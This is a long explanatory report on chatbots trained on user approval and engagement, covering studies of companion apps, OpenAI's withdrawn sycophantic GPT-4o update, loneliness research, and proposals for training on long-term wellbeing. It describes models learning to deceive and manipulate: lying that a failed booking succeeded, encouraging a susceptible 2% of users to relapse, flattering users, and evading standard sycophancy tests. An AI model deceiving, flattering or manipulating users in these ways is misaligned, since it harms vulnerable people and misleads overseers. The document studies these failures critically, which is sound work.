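Rewarding approval can go wrong in a different way, because some people approve of things that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), because exposing real people to the resulting chatbots would have been unethical and expensive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the chatbot to favor responses that had earned positive ratings and avoid those that had earned negative ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

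The researchers built four settings. In one, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to a drug, and liked being encouraged. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had worked. In the other two, it learned to play down the dangers of harmful choices when users asked for advice, and to agree with extreme political opinions.

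The researchers had designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so a model trained on their ratings unsurprisingly behaved badly. The more important experiment varied the proportion of such users. In the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice, and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes suggested that this 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave good advice to nearly everyone and harmful encouragement to the 2%. It could still identify them when their notes did not describe them as gullible.

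Some invented numbers show why training would produce this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of good advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Other users approve of good advice 80% of the time. If the chatbot gives everyone good advice, 78.8% of conversations get a thumbs up. If it encourages only the susceptible users, the figure rises to 80.2%. The company would see a small, welcome improvement in user satisfaction. With a million users, 20,000 would be getting dangerous advice and rating it highly.

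Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did little to expose the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

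The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their results show what training on approval can produce, but not that it has happened to Replika, whose users may be better judges than the simulated ones. Real users' approval can also mislead, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

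Companion apps would still be a bad place to take this risk, because they attract people who depend on them, and a dependent user tells the chatbot much that distinguishes her from everyone else.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

There is also evidence that companions help people. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because it makes people feel heard. Some of the conversations in the goodbye study came from that research, in which 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. Feeling heard has some value even if nothing else changes, particularly for someone who has nobody to talk to late at night.

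A longer randomized trial found no such benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot and others to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Both groups did so on about 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

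The trial found no significant harm from short daily use either, which is reassuring, though it can't rule out small benefits or harms. It may also be compatible with the earlier finding, because a conversation could make someone less lonely for an evening but not in general. The participants were told to use the chatbot, and the effect could be quite different for people who seek one out and talk to it for hours.

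The one difference Guingrich and Graziano found was that people in the chatbot group had a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, with an average score of 1.95 against 1.46 on day 7. Talking to the chatbot may have made people want more company, which would be good if they went out and found it. The conversations may instead have left them wanting something they were not getting. Replika's promise to complement real relationships depends on which explanation is right, and a measure of desire can't distinguish between them.

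Observational studies cover longer and heavier use, but they are harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively in general reported higher wellbeing, while those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they did so intensively. People with fewer friends and relatives around them were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, so their loneliness may have come first. However, the researchers found no evidence that chatbot companionship weakened the link between having a small social circle and feeling worse. A weaker link would have suggested that chatbots made up for missing friends.

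*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. If this link is causal, companions replace some of the human company they are supposed to complement. But depression could also lead people to see their friends less and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce much the same figures.

The companies' best argument resembles von Ahn's. If each conversation relieves loneliness, a chatbot that people return to will relieve more of it, and the alternative for many users is being alone. This argument is sound for users who would otherwise speak to nobody, but not for those who would otherwise have called a friend. Both kinds of user look the same in retention figures.

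Chai could have learned a lot about this in 2023 at little cost, because it had already randomly assigned more than 10,000 people to each version of its chatbot. After a month, it could have asked all of them, including those who had stopped using the app, how lonely they were and how often they saw other people. Even if only one in ten had answered, about 1,000 responses per version would have been enough to detect a difference of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

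### What a streak cannot do

A streak applies the same rule to everyone. A Duolingo learner can see that one lesson adds a day, and she can decide the number is silly. Duolingo's reminders adapt a little more, but its algorithm chose among messages that staff had written. A companion chatbot composes each reply for one person, using what that person has said. Hwb's *Replika*, a guide for families from the Welsh government's education service, notes that conversations can become more tailored as the chatbot learns about the user. The user can't see what the company rewarded or which replies the app discarded.

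Because companions talk, people also tend to be polite to them in a way they wouldn't be to a counter. In the goodbye experiment, some people reassured Jessie before leaving. A user can turn off Duolingo's notifications without explaining herself, but if she tells a companion that she wants to use it less, its reply may affect whether she does.

The largest difference concerns what people want to become. Suppose a shy man installs a companion app because he wants friends, though he has never had many and doesn't really know what having them would be like. He tells the chatbot he is dreading a quiz on Friday that some colleagues have invited him to. The chatbot might help him think of something to say and suggest that he go for an hour. Or it might sympathize, agree that his colleagues sound shallow, and offer a quiet evening of conversation instead. He would probably like the second reply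 better that night, and it would lead to more messages.

After a year of such replies, he might decide that he was never the sort of person who needs friends. Such a chatbot would affect him much as Callard's flatterers do. It might persuade him that he never wanted friends, whereas a streak can't persuade someone that she never wanted to learn Spanish, even if it distracts her from learning it. Even a careful survey would then mislead the company, because the man would say that the app had helped him.

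Value capture in Nguyen's sense usually involves a number, but this man's case does not. He replaced a vague hope with a simpler view of himself, which he reached in conversation with a product. He might be right, since some people do discover that they prefer solitude. An outsider would struggle to tell whether he discovered this about himself or was talked out of his hope, especially if the chatbot was rewarded for keeping him company.

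The same abilities could make a chatbot much more helpful than a streak counter, which can't respond to a half-formed wish. The chatbot can ask him on Saturday how the quiz went, notice that he enjoyed walking home with one colleague, and suggest inviting her to lunch. If this works, he will have less time for the app by spring.

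## ChatGPT: training on user approval and the promise not to maximize time

People use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork, emails and health questions. OpenAI does not sell it as a companion, but by 2025 many users were also asking it for deeply personal advice. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on users' approval, and in April 2025 it released a version so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In August, OpenAI told users that it cared more about whether ChatGPT had helped them than about how long they stayed.

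### The April 2025 update

OpenAI explained the failure within days in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and again in more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

To update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI had it write answers to many prompts, scored the answers with several reward signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting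 sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. A woman shows ChatGPT the first chapter of her novel. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a gushing reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval gets 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the gushing reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would pass if OpenAI tested them separately, but would produce flattery together. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

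The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions about subjects such as math and coding, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that staff called this version HH. Four employees told them that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

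The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If people reward praise with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn that rating will also do well in a test that counts it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

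The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone noticed the problem. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps that discussion never reached the formal review. In either case, managers chose favourable numbers over a few colleagues' impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

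The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The test users may have liked HH partly because each saw only their own compliments, and people will value being called a genius less once they read online that ChatGPT has said the same to everybody else.

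Chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose recent gains in math, science and coding. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on their choices. Early versions trained this way were hardly any better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. Some staff had warned that overusing these choices could make the model unsafe.

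Others at OpenAI had worried about engagement years before ChatGPT. In 2020, when Replika ran on an OpenAI model, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was alarmed that vulnerable people were relying on it. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

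### How approval differs from time and from benefit

Suppose the novelist wants to become a better writer. If ChatGPT calls her chapter brilliant, she may press thumbs-up and close the app after a minute. If it points out that all her characters talk alike, she may be annoyed, press thumbs-down, and then spend two hours rewriting the dialogue with its help. A company that rewarded approval would favour the praise. Rewarding time spent would favour the criticism, which in this case also teaches her something.

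Time spent in an app can be a worse guide to how well it serves users than their votes. Someone who needs seven attempts to get a working spreadsheet formula spends longer in the app than someone who gets it at once, so a time metric would favor the worse service. Chai's first engagement reward had this fault, which a thumbs-up avoids. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that ignored these votes would lose useful information.

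The spreadsheet user can tell immediately whether the formula works, but the novelist rates the reply long before she finds out whether the praise was deserved. She is an aspirant in Callard's terms, and she judges the reply by the standards she is trying to improve. Her approval is therefore least reliable on the questions where she most needs help. If she could already hear that her characters sound alike, she would need the criticism less.

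A vote also rates a single reply, while the effects of flattery accumulate. One generous comment on a first chapter might encourage her to write a second, but a year of the same comment on every chapter would leave her no better at telling which ones worked. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help, because after a year she will know what literary agents thought of the book. But people can stay satisfied for a long time with something that holds them back, like the shy man whose chatbot persuaded him that he didn't need friends.

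### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company wants people to get what they need from ChatGPT, whether that is an answer, a new skill or a step towards a goal, "and then get back to your life". OpenAI says it cares more about whether users do what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." It also said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term.

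In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend. ChatGPT should ask her questions and weigh the pros and cons with her, but leave the decision to her. OpenAI said this behaviour was coming soon. It is close to Callard's idea of a helper who supports a person's own work without replacing it.

However, OpenAI's statement says the company still uses one engagement metric, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is fair for a woman who asks about her lab results on Monday and her lease on Thursday, but poor for someone who returns because she no longer trusts herself to answer an email alone.

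The standard of "having done what you came for" has a similar weakness, since it works best for people who came with a definite task. A lonely man who opens ChatGPT at eleven at night to talk will have done what he came for whether he stops at half past eleven or at four in the morning.

OpenAI also began using a pop-up during long sessions to ask users whether it was a good time for a break. Unlike the companion apps' messages urging users to stay, the pop-up interrupts people who might otherwise have carried on. In the example OpenAI published, the two buttons were labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither fit a user who wanted to stop but had not found the conversation helpful. If OpenAI counted clicks on the second button as approval, it would overestimate how much long sessions help.

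### Targets for daily users

Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had written to staff that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

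OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and repeated that return visits show it is useful.

The target does not contradict the August statement, which keeps return visits as a measure. Like Duolingo's goal of 100 million daily users, it could be met while people spent less time in the app. But it gives staff a reason to add visits of any kind. If the average weekly user opened ChatGPT on 3.5 days a week, one extra day about every six weeks would raise DAU by the full 5%. The novelist might use her extra day to work on a difficult scene or to be told again that her last one was wonderful, and DAU would rise by the same amount either way.

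In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that in a memo he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising. According to the Journal, his first priority in the memo was to improve the model through "better use of user signals" so that it would top rankings such as LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

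Approval and return visits are different, but they had risen together at OpenAI. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals produced a "wow" increase in daily users, not merely a statistically significant one. A company that wants more daily users therefore has a reason to train on approval, even if it never rewards the model for return visits.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to stop feedback signals from becoming too powerful. Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed employees, but OpenAI accepted that it uses these signals and discussed how carefully it does so.

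A company with a safer model has a legitimate reason to want more users, because its safeguards can't protect people who find the model cold and move to a rival with weaker ones. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less agreeable, and psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared the two found it better at detecting mental health problems. Many users were still angry about the change, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user argued on Reddit that OpenAI should take users' strong bonds with GPT-4o "as a measure of success", which may be fair for people who wanted a companion.

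ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's larger target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

More daily use is good for people only if using ChatGPT helps them, or at least does them no harm. In late 2024, before the sycophantic update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab began studying how use affects people.

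Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with power users, who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

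The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Power users were slightly more likely than the comparison group to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. They also reported slightly more distress at changes to its voice or personality. This was nine months before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The survey may therefore have missed many of the heaviest voice users.

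*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomized trial, in full. Over 28 days, 981 people had 31,857 conversations with ChatGPT, slightly more than one per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

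| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in each group? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Yes | No significant effect in the revised analysis |
| Personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations | Yes | No significant effect in the revised analysis |
| Voice or text, among people with equal use | Only partly | Better wellbeing with voice, in the first analysis |
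| Heavier or lighter use | No | Worse outcomes with heavier use |

The third comparison is weaker than it looks. The trial assigned voice or text at random, but voice may have changed how long people talked. Heavy users of voice may then have been different kinds of people from heavy users of text, and comparing them undoes part of the randomization. Fang and colleagues' revised analysis, from October 2025, emphasizes the absence of significant effects, but with about 330 people in each format, the trial could have missed small ones.

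The finding about heavy use is the most relevant to a DAU target, but it is a correlation. MIT Media Lab calls the links with individual traits and extended daily use "not causal". A man whose marriage has just ended may talk to ChatGPT for three hours a night and be lonely at the end of the month, but he might have been lonelier without it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly encourage some people to use ChatGPT less.

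OpenAI had the first results of its research on emotional reliance in March 2025, a month before it released HH. But it conceded in its second post-mortem that this research had not yet become part of its process for approving new versions.

That autumn OpenAI published an analysis its safety team had done after GPT-5's release. In a sample of conversations, 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. With so many users, some would have had a crisis anyway, so neither the cases nor the percentages establish how much of the harm ChatGPT caused.

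The 0.15% figure shows why a small A/B test is a poor safeguard. A test with 10,000 people on each version would include about 15 such users in each group. If a new version made attachment a fifth more common, the company would expect 18 instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all of ChatGPT's users, the same increase would affect another 240,000 people.

### Advertising, Pulse and the Model Spec in 2026

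In January 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that OpenAI would soon test advertisements in ChatGPT and charge advertisers for views, not clicks. This plan weakens OpenAI's argument in the August statement that its goals match its users' because people ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul". Charging for views gives OpenAI a reason to prolong some conversations, as with companion apps funded by advertising, whereas charging for clicks would have rewarded it for steering users towards a purchase.

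OpenAI has publicly committed not to act on that reason. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the Spec commits the company to optimizing responses for user benefit, "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

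This is clearer than the August statement, because it covers revenue and how OpenAI optimizes the responses themselves. But "non-beneficial" is hard to apply. The novelist might benefit from two hours of rewriting dialogue but not from two hours of compliments. Both count as time on site, so somebody at OpenAI has to decide which is beneficial. If they decide by asking whether she liked the session, the commitment again depends on her approval.

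The Spec is also limited to the model. It doesn't cover advertising sales or the decision to send people messages they haven't requested. OpenAI has been moving toward such messages with Pulse, which prepares personalized updates without waiting for a question. WAN-IFRA (2026), an association of news publishers, reported that OpenAI's Varun Shetty presented Pulse and connected apps to publishers as ways to engage readers outside the publishers' own sites. An unrequested update could remind the novelist of the scene she had promised herself to finish, or it could give her a reason to open ChatGPT on a morning when she would have been writing. If OpenAI judges Pulse by how many people open it, both outcomes will count as successes.

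Alongside the March post, OpenAI released a set of tests of how well its models follow the Spec. On its alignment blog, it reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and warned that older models score slightly lower because it judged them against newer policies. The improvement is probably real, but an overall score that combines many kinds of behaviour could rise while flattery stayed the same. The tests also cannot check the promise about time on site, which OpenAI lists among commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour because it concerns the purpose of the training.

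### Anthropic's trusted friend

By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its chatbot Claude says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We go back to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

This standard is easier to apply to a reply than "user benefit". A good friend would tell the novelist that her characters sound alike, and would be pleased if she joined a writers' group and called less often. It is harder to apply to a company, because a friend doesn't collect a subscription. It also doesn't help anyone reading a retention chart, because the chart doesn't show whether people come back out of compulsion or because the product is useful.

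The constitution also accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can provide it. If she has said she wants to improve, Claude should help her learn. A self-improvement app needs this distinction, but it depends on the user knowing and saying what she wants. Someone who only vaguely thinks she might like to be a programmer may ask for finished code for years, and on reflection see nothing wrong with it.

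### What an outsider could check

Outsiders could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test on ChatGPT and Claude. They could also submit the same weak short story to each chatbot many times, half the time as the user's own work and half the time as a stranger's, and compare the praise. If the user's work got much more, that would show the company was falling short of its stated aim. A small gap would be reassuring about the replies, but outsiders still wouldn't know what the company had rewarded in training.

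To check OpenAI's commitment on time and revenue, an outside auditor would need to see the reward signals used to train each version of ChatGPT, their weights, and the A/B results that managers saw before approving the version. The most persuasive evidence would be a version that OpenAI rejected because it served users worse, even though it brought more of them back each day. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, so an auditor could check its records of later decisions to see how often it has blocked versions that tested well.

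An auditor would need the same records from Anthropic, since a company can describe a caring friend in its constitution and still choose between versions of Claude by retention. Applying the friend standard also requires evidence about why people return. Researchers could pay randomly chosen users to stop using Claude for a month, then compare their mood, work and social contact with those of users who kept it. If those who stopped were better off and many still went straight back, compulsion would be a likely explanation. The heaviest users would be the most informative to study, but some may rely on Claude for emotional support, so the researchers would have to reduce their use gradually and make sure they had someone else to talk to.

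## Ways to reward progress instead of use

A company that only wanted its users to be happy could still make them worse off if it judged their happiness by how long they stayed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this happens with a mathematical model of someone browsing a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The company in the model has no profit motive, so better intentions alone would not solve the problem.

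### When longer use means less value

In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful side's preferences as her real ones.

Imagine a woman watching short videos in Spanish. Each video is worth v to her until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each video there is a chance q that she still wants more. The time a video takes is worth W to her, because she could be doing something else. The chance that impulse carries her on to another video is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The expected number of videos per session, T, and their expected net value to her, S, are

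T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants to watch and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The table sets W at 1 and uses invented values for the rest.

| Version of the app | v | q | p | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
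| As moreish as she will tolerate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of five videos, but one is worth ten times as much to her as the other. An A/B test that measured session length would show no difference between them. If the company keeps making the original more moreish, sessions will grow from two videos to six. After that, each visit would leave her worse off, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey", and her departure would surprise a company that had seen only rising engagement.

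She watches twice as many videos in the padded version as in the original because each one gives her less of what she came for, and impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging version is not the most valuable one, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less value per item. A language course could easily do the latter by spreading one lesson's grammar over three.

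Moreishness can also help. Suppose whatever makes the videos harder to stop watching also makes them more enjoyable, so v rises to 3 + 2p. At p = 0.5 she watches three videos instead of two, and their net value rises from 4 to 5. This is roughly the argument for a good streak. But a company that maximized session length would raise p to about 0.88, where she watches more than nine videos and gains nothing.

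Engagement is a fair proxy when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. To check whether this holds for its product, a company could ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answers with how much they actually spend. A user of the second version would say two videos and watch five, which implies that p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this unwanted use, because someone who never opens the app has none, while the woman in the streak example watches one video more than she meant to and is still better off.

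The model fits aspirants less well because it assumes that the thoughtful side knows what the videos are worth on average. A beginner may think a difficult Spanish film isn't worth her time, even though it would be worth far more to the speaker she could become. Both her impulses and her considered judgment would then lead her away from it.

### Asking people later

One proposal is to train chatbots on what happens after the conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every company offering a large language model should provide a widely accessible mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Immediate approval would remain a reasonable target for tasks like coding.

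The company would contact willing users days or weeks later and ask, for example, whether they regretted a decision or had made progress toward a goal. It would use the answers to test the chatbot and, once researchers had validated them, to train it. The difficulty is working out which of many replies contributed to an outcome weeks later. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, at increasing cost:

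- Score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement.
- Train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, and use its predictions as a reward.
- Collect the real outcomes, and train the chatbot to prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

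One example is a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may be true. But hearing it for weeks can lead the user to put off an honest look at the relationship, and rating each reply separately would not detect this.

The two signals that are easier to collect are also proxies. If people who end a conversation with "that's much clearer now" tend to have fewer regrets, a chatbot trained on predicted regret may learn to get people to say that. A company could check for this by collecting real outcomes from a random sample of users and never training on them, as Duolingo kept its quiz questions out of its lessons.

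Real outcomes can mislead too. A novelist who never shows her chapters to anyone may never regret believing ChatGPT's praise. A coach could spare her regret by talking her out of sending the book to agents, or improve her record of progress by suggesting an easier goal. Measuring both regret and progress would help a little, since she may later regret not trying something harder. An independent reader's opinion of her chapters would help more.

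Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns. They want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who have agreed. They also argue that companies already train on engagement and retention, whose long-term effects nobody audits. This is a good argument for trying the idea, but people who choose a coach that will challenge them are probably not the ones most at risk from flattery. A company could also publish excellent results for its wellbeing mode while most of its users stayed with the default.

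### A duty of loyalty

Another approach starts from what the company owes the user. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that the developer of an AI assistant can become a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who has discretion over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. An assistant built for advice or companionship presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over months. In Lange's view, that invitation to rely on it creates the duty even if the terms of service deny it. The argument covers tutoring assistants but not digital platforms in general, so it might apply to Duolingo's Lily but not to the streak.

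A fiduciary can be disloyal without doing any damage. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on the judgment of someone with a stake in the decision. If Lange is right, a critic of a companion app would only need to show that the company's interest in retention had shaped the app's replies against users' interests, not that the app had made people lonelier, which existing studies can't settle.

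Lange sorts the signals a company might train on by the kind of problem they raise. Feedback that tracks users' benefit raises none. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't correct for this because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. By this standard, OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 looks mainly like a failure of competence. The later target of 5% more daily users comes closer to a conflict of interest.

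A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If she cannot, she must neutralize it, so that it doesn't affect her judgment, and if that fails too, she must stop the conflicted activity. Lange proposes four ways to neutralize the conflict:

- separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant is trained and tested
- have independent reviewers check the training against users' interests
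- record the reasons for each decision that affects users
- make identifiable people answerable for those decisions.

At Duolingo, by contrast, the chief executive reviews every experiment, so questions of teaching and retention meet on one desk.

Lange admits that neutralizing the conflict may not work. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but a commercial assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what the company trains the model to do, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. Until that changes, the rule points toward stopping, which presumably means no longer using retention in training, since a company could do that and keep selling the assistant. Few companies would do so voluntarily, and Lange offers the duty as a standard for how companies organize themselves, not as a ground for individual lawsuits. Lange also notes that critics of similar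 proposals for digital platforms doubt that anyone could enforce them at scale, and fear that the word "fiduciary" would displace stronger rules.

### Effects that build up over months

Even a loyal company would have to find out how months of use affect people. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current training neglects these effects because it relies on people's immediate judgments of replies. They review possible long-term harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of who they are. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Each use may have been sensible on its own, and the specialists would probably have rated it highly at the time.

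Denton and colleagues at Google draw a warning from recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on video and social media sites. Companies first tuned these systems for clicks and views. When clicks proved to be a poor guide to users' interests, many companies switched to "long-term value", but they mostly defined it as retention or sustained engagement. A company that replaces clicks with a year's retention is still measuring use, only over a longer period. Chai's 30-day retention figures and OpenAI's reliance on return visits have the same limitation.

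Measuring the person is much harder. Diary studies and surveys that follow people for months are difficult to run on a large scale, and many things besides the chatbot influence a user's life. Denton and colleagues add that the results usually arrive after developers have finished the model and seldom affect how they train the next one. They call for new ways to turn such evidence into training targets but do not provide one. Companies also replace models often, so a year-long study may describe a chatbot that nobody uses any more. A company could partly get around this by randomly assigning each user a policy, such as how readily the chatbot praises their work, and keeping it the same as the models change.

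*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the chatbot as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, and using questionnaires that psychologists have already validated. It acknowledges that people drop out of long trials, that volunteers are not typical users, and that people may talk differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

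Mitchell and colleagues see promise in having a model estimate loneliness from what people type, instead of using a questionnaire, but caution that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that depend on the context. Training a chatbot on these estimates would add another risk, because people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to. A relentlessly cheerful chatbot might get cheerful messages from users who were no happier.

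### Testing a goal against a preference

Companies can run a cheaper test before release. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which what a person wants now conflicts with what they want in the long run. In one, someone looks for reasons to buy something but needs to stick to a budget. In another, someone is drawn to extreme workouts but would be safer building up slowly.

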